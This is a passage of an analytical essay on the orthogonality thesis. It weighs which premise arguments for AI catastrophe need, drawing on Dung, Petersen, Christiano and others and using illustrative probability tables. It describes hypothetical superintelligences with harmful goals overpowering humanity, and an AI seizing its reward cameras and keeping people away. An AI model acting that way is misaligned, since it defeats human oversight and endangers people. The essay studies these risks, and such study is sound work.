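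Arguments for AI catastrophe also need three other premises. The first is that the training methods people use often produce goals that nobody intended. The second, instrumental convergence, is that most such goals would give a capable agent reasons to seek power and resist interference. The third is that people would be unable to detect or stop such an agent in time.

The table below varies only *g*. The last column multiplies the probability of catastrophe by a world population of eight billion.

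| *g* | Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 800 million |
| 5% | 1% | 80 million |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 1.6 million |
| One in a billion | One in five billion | 1.6 |

Every row is consistent with the orthogonality thesis and describes an existential risk in Häggström's sense. Governments would have reason to act on a probability of 0.1%, which supports Müller and Cannon's remark about unlikely catastrophes, but not on one in a billion. People who also count everyone who might live in the future will act on smaller probabilities, but they still need an estimate, because the effort could instead go to preventing other disasters. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accepts that any real uncertainty justifies some concern about AI, but adds that the more confident people are that AIs will have good goals, the more they should favour competing causes.

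The strong thesis instead affects the last row. If wanting paperclips made a superintelligence slower or less reliable, people would have a better chance of stopping it, so the 50% in that row should be lower. If the strong thesis is true, people don't have that advantage, but the thesis doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine.

Some arguments for catastrophe barely depend on *g*. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would bring and the ease with which people could then create dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI escapes control. He thinks that many people mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. Someone could accept his argument and have no opinion about sand-counters. The argument does assume either that a superintelligence would not refuse on moral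 grounds to help dangerous people, or that they could use its discoveries without its help.

### Removing a reason for confidence

Defenders can reply that the thesis was never meant to supply a probability. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, the thesis is meant to answer the intuition that it would be stupid for a superintelligence to pursue things people find boring or pointless. Similarly, according to Arbital, the thesis "just asserts" that the space of possible designs contains AIs that make paperclips, as well as nice ones. Arbital contrasts this with "inevitablist" views, which a single possible counterexample would refute, such as the view that an AI built to make paperclips would reject its goal as stupid and come to value all sapient life.

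This is a fair account of what the leading defenders wrote, including Bostrom's "cannot blithely assume". It also fits the place of the thesis in Yudkowsky and Soares's work. They name and defend the thesis in the supplement to their book. In *Resources for Introduction*, they say that the book covers their entire core argument and that the supplement's extended discussions add details that "weren't essential" to it. Yet Aaronson, in a blog post that shares the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the thesis "one of the crucial underpinnings" of their case for doom.

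Both descriptions can be right, depending on what the reader already believes. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that any superintelligence would discover and adopt good goals, and thinks there would otherwise be a 20% chance of harmful ones. Their *g* is 0.1 × 20%, or 2%. If the case for orthogonality removed that confidence entirely, *g* would rise to 20%, and the estimated risk of catastrophe would be ten times higher. The same case would change nothing for a reader who never expected intelligence to bring good goals. The 20% needs separate support, and a reader who put that chance at 0.1% would end with a *g* of only 0.1%.

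*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* concedes that the arguments for the thesis may help counter complacency but concludes that the thesis, properly understood, has "almost no practical relevance". That conclusion goes too far, because serious critics still expect intelligence to improve an AI's goals. Müller and Cannon, for example, think a general superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do.

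How much the thesis should reduce someone's confidence that a superintelligence would have good goals depends on the reason for that confidence. Logical possibility counters the view that good goals are part of what "intelligence" means, and physical possibility counters the view that some law about minds guarantees them. Practical orthogonality counters the view that every workable way of building a superintelligence would make it good. Independence, if anyone could establish it, would counter the weaker view that superintelligences only tend to have good goals.

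None of these readings addresses the more ordinary hope that AIs will have good goals because their developers want them to. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists a version of this first among its reasons to expect intelligence and good goals to go together. If building an AI with human-compatible goals were not much harder than building any other, most developers would do it, and the essay suggests that their wish not to destroy the world could outweigh even great technical difficulty. MIRI replies that developers can't yet give a superintelligence a chosen goal, however much they want to, and which side is right depends on how training shapes an AI's goals.

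## The weakest premise the catastrophe argument needs

Evidence about training can show how likely harmful goals are, but it may not persuade someone who is sure that intelligence alone would make an AI safe. The orthogonality thesis answers that person, but it claims far more than it needs to, because a single harmful goal compatible with high intelligence would be enough to refute them.

### From any goal to one harmful goal

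The table lists five candidates for the premise, roughly from strongest to weakest. A harmful goal here means one that would lead a superintelligence to act in ways people could not survive.

| Candidate premise | What would refute it | Would people then be safe? |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence could pursue any tractable goal at no extra cost. | One such goal that always slows a superintelligence down | No |
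| The laws of nature allow a superintelligence with more or less any goal. | A large class of goals that no real superintelligence could have | Only if it includes every harmful goal |
| People able to build a superintelligence could give it more or less any goal. | A large class of goals that no method can instil | Only if it includes every harmful goal |
| People able to build a superintelligence could build one with a harmful goal. | Proof that no workable method produces a harmful goal | Yes |
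| High intelligence does not by itself guarantee goals compatible with human survival. | Proof that intelligence always brings such goals | Yes |

The strongest formulation does not strictly imply the next, since a goal might add no difficulty in principle and still be beyond human engineers. Each formulation below that does imply the next, provided that people can build a superintelligence at all. If they could give it any goal, they could give it a harmful one, and if they could do that, intelligence does not guarantee harmless goals. Armstrong also moves from a bolder claim to a weaker one about agents people could build, and says that the weaker claim keeps nearly all the practical implications.

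The last premise, that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, is too weak to support a conclusion about danger. It would still be true if the only workable way to build a superintelligence were to copy a single kind-hearted person, but then nobody could build a harmful one. So the argument needs at least the premise that people could build a harmful superintelligence.

### Dung's premise

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung points out that arguments for existential risk assume that a superintelligence could have morally bad goals, and that the orthogonality thesis may be logically stronger than this assumption. Müller and Cannon's reconstruction of the argument needs little more than this. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a LessWrong post about their paper, one of them infers from the thesis only that a superintelligence "might have a goal"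 at odds with human existence.

Dung defends his premise by defending the whole thesis, which implies it. He takes the most care with the objection that moral thinking is part of intelligence, so a machine that surpasses people at every kind of reasoning would surpass them at ethics too. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove an AI's moral sense without damaging the rest of its mind.

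Dung replies that moral reasoning is an ability, while the thesis is about what an agent wants. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no wish to act on them. It might also be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to do so. This is the same reasoning as in the example of Gandhi and the pill. Dung's blog summary of the same title applies it to a football player who wants his team to win and might join the other side if that goal changed.

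People change their final goals, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence would not. He suggests that its final goal may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. He also suggests that an AI's goals may come from a process separate from its reasoning, even if human goals do not. He briefly considers the view that moral judgements always motivate whoever makes them, and thinks it would show only that a machine that was not motivated was not making sincere moral judgements.

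Dung's reply to Railton is incomplete. Dung says that a critic would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities, and that his opponents do not attempt this. But if responding to moral features includes caring about them, Railton's hypothesis is such an attempt. The hypothesis is about how learning usually goes, and Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. It therefore bears on how likely a harmful superintelligence is, but doesn't challenge Dung's claim that a superintelligence could be harmful.

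Dung's positive argument comes from reinforcement learning. Engineers can train a system to do well on more or less any reward function, as long as rewards are not too rare. Systems have become very good at collecting rewards that make no sense. One video-game player, for example, moves in circles forever because circling scores points. Dung argues that in such systems the reward function corresponds to the final goal, skill at earning rewards corresponds to intelligence, and the two are independent.

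The narrow premise hardly depends on whether a trained system's goal matches its reward. The two may differ, as the human taste for sugar differs from the reproduction that natural selection favoured. If training does instil the reward as a goal, someone could choose a harmful reward, and if it instils something else, developers get goals they did not choose, with no reason to think all of those would be harmless. A more important gap, which Dung leaves open, is that nobody knows whether a system could learn the full range of a superintelligence's abilities from any reward function or only from some. He is also unsure how far the argument applies to systems trained by other means.

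An argument that people might die out has to depend on whether a superintelligence's goals are compatible with human survival, rather than on whether those goals are morally bad. A superintelligence that kept every human alive and well fed in a cage would have morally bad goals, but it would not cause extinction. Dung also admits in a footnote that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and adds that people probably ought not to resist it in that case.

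### Testing the premise by breaking the thesis

We can test how much of the thesis the argument uses by supposing that the thesis is false and checking whether people are any safer. In this example, developers always try to build a superintelligence whose goals are compatible with human survival. They succeed 60% of the time and otherwise build one with harmful goals. The percentages in the table are invented, and the rows differ only in which goals a superintelligence can have.

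| How the thesis fails | Machines with harmful goals | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Every capable AI converges on humane goals. | 0% | It collapses. |
| A few odd goals are impossible, such as the wish to be stupid. | 40% | None |
| All very simple goals are impossible, including counting sand and making paperclips. | About 40%, if failed attempts mostly produce complicated goals | Almost none |
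| Humane goals are impossible. | Close to 100% | It becomes much stronger. |
| Only goals about the AI's own sense data are stable. | Close to 100% | It becomes much stronger. |
| Only the goal of spreading itself is stable. | Close to 100% | It becomes much stronger. |

The row about simple goals is the most surprising. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange and complicated preferences. A proof that no superintelligence could want only paperclips would not rule those out, even though it would look like a great victory for the critics.

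Most of the other ways the thesis could fail would make things worse. Christiano, who doubted it more than most of its readers on Arbital, wrote there that "most plausible failures of orthogonality are bad news, perhaps very bad news." If any goals are ruled out, he expects human-friendly ones to be among them, perhaps because, as Arbital reports, only goals about sense data can be checked.

If Christiano is right about sense data, developers could still build a superintelligence and reward it when its cameras showed contented people. But its goal would be the camera images, and the safest way to secure them might be to take control of the cameras and keep everybody away. Developers would have even less to work with if only self-spreading agents were stable, since people use land and energy that such an agent could use to make more copies of itself. Christiano's other suggestion, that complicated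 goals require slightly more computing, is much less alarming, because on his model a small handicap does little harm.

A comment on *orthogonality is expensive* applies similar reasoning to AIs whose goals can change in only a few ways. On the commenter's reading of the pessimists, an AI of modest intelligence starts with a useful goal, and each increase in its intelligence shifts that goal slightly. Goals compatible with human life are like a thin thread running through an enormous space, so limiting the directions of these shifts makes little difference unless they all happen to follow the thread.

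Suppose an AI goes through 20 upgrades, and each one pushes its goal in one of ten equally likely directions, one of which leads away from any concern for people. The chance that none of the upgrades takes that direction is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If there were 1,000 directions and 100 of them were bad, the chance would be the same. Restricting how goals can change therefore lowers the risk only if it reduces the proportion of bad directions. This calculation assumes that nobody notices and reverses a bad change between upgrades, which is the point on which optimists and pessimists about training disagree.

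### What a reassuring convergence would have to be like

Only one row of the table refutes the catastrophe argument, and even that row is stronger than the argument's opponents need, because an AI could leave people alive without being humane. In the dialogue that opens the If Anyone Builds It supplement, one bird hopes that advanced aliens would build a few nests the way birds consider correct, because it would take only a tiny fraction of their wealth. If all superintelligences cared about people even that much, humanity might survive on a small share of their resources. Another bird answers that the aliens would give correct nests no priority at all, not just a low one. She finds love and friendship more likely to arise in other evolved species, but is less hopeful about a machine.

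Convergence on good goals would also have to begin at a low enough level of intelligence to prevent catastrophe. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity by being better than people in a few strategically important areas, while still well short of superintelligence. If good goals appeared only above some very high level of intelligence, a less capable machine could overpower humanity first.

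*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that short-run convergence could be enough, because paperclip maximizers would have little hope of conquering the universe if friendly AIs had a decent head start. Such convergence might come about if an AI could not model social behaviour well without some real sense of social responsibility, or if complex behaviour required consciousness and consciousness brought a drive towards well-being. The essay presents these possibilities as plausible but does not claim that they are likely.

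The catastrophe argument needs only the premise that, among the AIs people might build and be unable to control, at least one kind would have goals that people could not survive. This denies only that all such AIs would converge on goals compatible with human survival. The premise does not depend on whether an AI could have the goal of counting grains of sand, calculating pi or making paperclips, or on what goals would be possible for AIs that people will never be able to build.

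Stated this way, the premise follows from the argument's claim about likelihood. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the first superintelligence will have harmful goals has already accepted that people could build one. A finished argument for catastrophe could therefore leave the premise out, but its defenders need it when a critic rejects every estimate of likelihood in advance on the ground that a truly intelligent machine would have good goals.

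### The thesis as a reason for hope

Yudkowsky also uses the thesis to support the optimistic claim that it is possible to build a nice AI. The other reason his article gives for discussing the thesis is that people might fail to build one, in which case "the AI will not automatically decide to be nice instead."

The hopeful claim would be false if a superintelligence could want anything except the welfare of people. The claim also requires niceness to be a tractable goal. Yudkowsky adds this condition himself, limiting the claim to senses of "nice" in which a person could say how to be nice to someone if paid a billion dollars to do it. A good nurse can usually work out how to be kind to a patient, so niceness in the everyday sense probably qualifies. It is harder to say what would count as being nice to eight billion people who disagree with one another, and to their descendants.

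Most arguments for the thesis support this claim less well than they support the possibility of a paperclip maximizer. The formulas that work with any utility function will work with a humane one only if somebody can write it down. The argument from payment holds only if the employer can tell when the job is done, which is easier with paperclips than with humane goals.

In his comment on the article, Geraschenko did not find orthogonality a convincing reason to believe in powerful agents whose values match humanity's. He thought it would be more convincing to argue that humanity could grow to have arbitrarily great cognitive power. That argument has the advantage of starting from minds that already have human values. But it is not a proof either, because people's values might change as their minds grew, as Taylor expects of minds in general.

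The catastrophe argument needs only the premise that if designers fail to give a machine good goals, the goals it ends up with won't turn into good ones. Those goals would mostly be close to what the designers intended. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, recalls two examples from the literature. A superintelligence told to maximize smiles might cover everything within reach with microscopic smiling faces, and one told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into smiles. Either machine could understand that its designers wanted happiness, but it would not switch to pursuing happiness, because that would lead to fewer smiles by its own count.

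The word "automatically" matters because designers might be able to build an AI that revises its goals. Petersen describes a proposal, which Bostrom discusses in his 2014 book, for an AI that considers many possible utility functions and weights each by its current estimate of how likely that function is to be the right one. As the AI learned more about the world, its working goal would change. But the designers would supply the criterion for "right", and Petersen observes that this pushes most of the problem back a step. If the criterion were people's reported satisfaction, for instance, the AI might correct many mistakes about what satisfies people but never stop treating their reports as what matters.

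A reader can therefore be confident of the warning that a failed attempt to build a nice AI will not correct itself, but doubt the hope that an attempt can succeed. If only goals about sense data are stable, the warning is true and no attempt can succeed. If all capable AIs become humane, a nice AI is certain and the warning is false. Yudkowsky needs harmful and humane goals both to be achievable, and he uses "any goal" to cover both, although the evidence for one is quite different from the evidence for the other.

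### Whether anyone denies it

A premise this modest can seem trivial. Geraschenko worried that the thesis is "true-but-useless" when its supporters defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they try to use it in an argument. Armstrong concedes that someone who rejects objective morality might find the thesis too obvious to need defending. Even opponents of the catastrophe argument often accept the modest version. The economist Bryan Caplan, who is sceptical about the danger, agreed with Yudkowsky on Econlib in 2016 that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he found the rest of Yudkowsky's summary of the thesis full of jargon and declined to judge it.

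According to Arbital, its contributors know of no one who has studied the question seriously and believes that sufficiently capable AIs automatically adopt human-friendly goals. This is hard to check, because someone who held that belief might not be counted as having studied the question seriously. The belief is easy to find elsewhere. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by the psychologists Myers and Everett, describes an unspoken assumption that better performance will bring better morals.

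Some writers defend the assumption openly. *Solace*, an essay by an AI adviser, argues from the moral sensitivity of exceptionally gifted children that "smarter systems lean toward kindness and fairness". The children have human brains and human upbringings, so the comparison can't show what intelligence would do without them. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a forum post, defines intelligence to include the ability to tell better from worse, and its subtitle concludes that superintelligence poses no existential threat. This doesn't follow, because a machine that didn't meet this definition could still be a superb planner.

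Academic philosophy offers more serious reasons to deny the premise. Armstrong reports that the computer scientist András Kornai started from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's theory that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents. If every AI obeyed that principle, the premise would be false. Armstrong also cites Mark Waser, who argues that any AI that begins with some mild constraints will be drawn to certain moralities. This is a weaker objection, because people might build an AI without those constraints.

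Petersen considers a related idea from Immanuel Kant and Christine Korsgaard, that acting on a consistent policy is enough to make someone ethical. He writes that if they were right and intelligence required coherence, any superintelligence would be ethical. But he calls the idea highly controversial and mentions Allan Gibbard's reply that a ruler like Caligula could be thoroughly coherent in trying to cause as much suffering as possible.

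His own argument aims at something less than a guarantee:

1. Nobody can program a final goal of any real complexity in advance. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long.
2. A superintelligence with a complex goal must therefore learn what the goal is.
3. Learning a final goal means adjusting it until it fits with everything else the agent believes and wants.
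4. Petersen thinks that a superintelligence will hold certain beliefs that, under this kind of reasoning, are enough to make it behave ethically.

The steps about learning are plausible for vague goals, and they could make a paperclip maximizer less frightening. If something counts as a paperclip only when somebody might use it to clip paper, the machine has a reason to keep people and paper around. The argument then depends on the beliefs in the last step and on the AI having a complex goal, since Petersen treats simple goals as a separate problem. He presents the argument as devil's advocacy and concludes that ethical superintelligence is "more probable" than Bostrom allows. Someone could accept all of this and still agree that people might build a harmful machine.

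A person can also doubt the premise and still fear AI. The essay *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* bases its case on objective morality, which its author considers about 85% likely, and ends with a credence near 50% in the thesis. The same author puts the chance that AI ends humanity at about 8%. If all of that risk depends on the thesis being true, becoming certain of the thesis would raise the author's estimate to about 16%.
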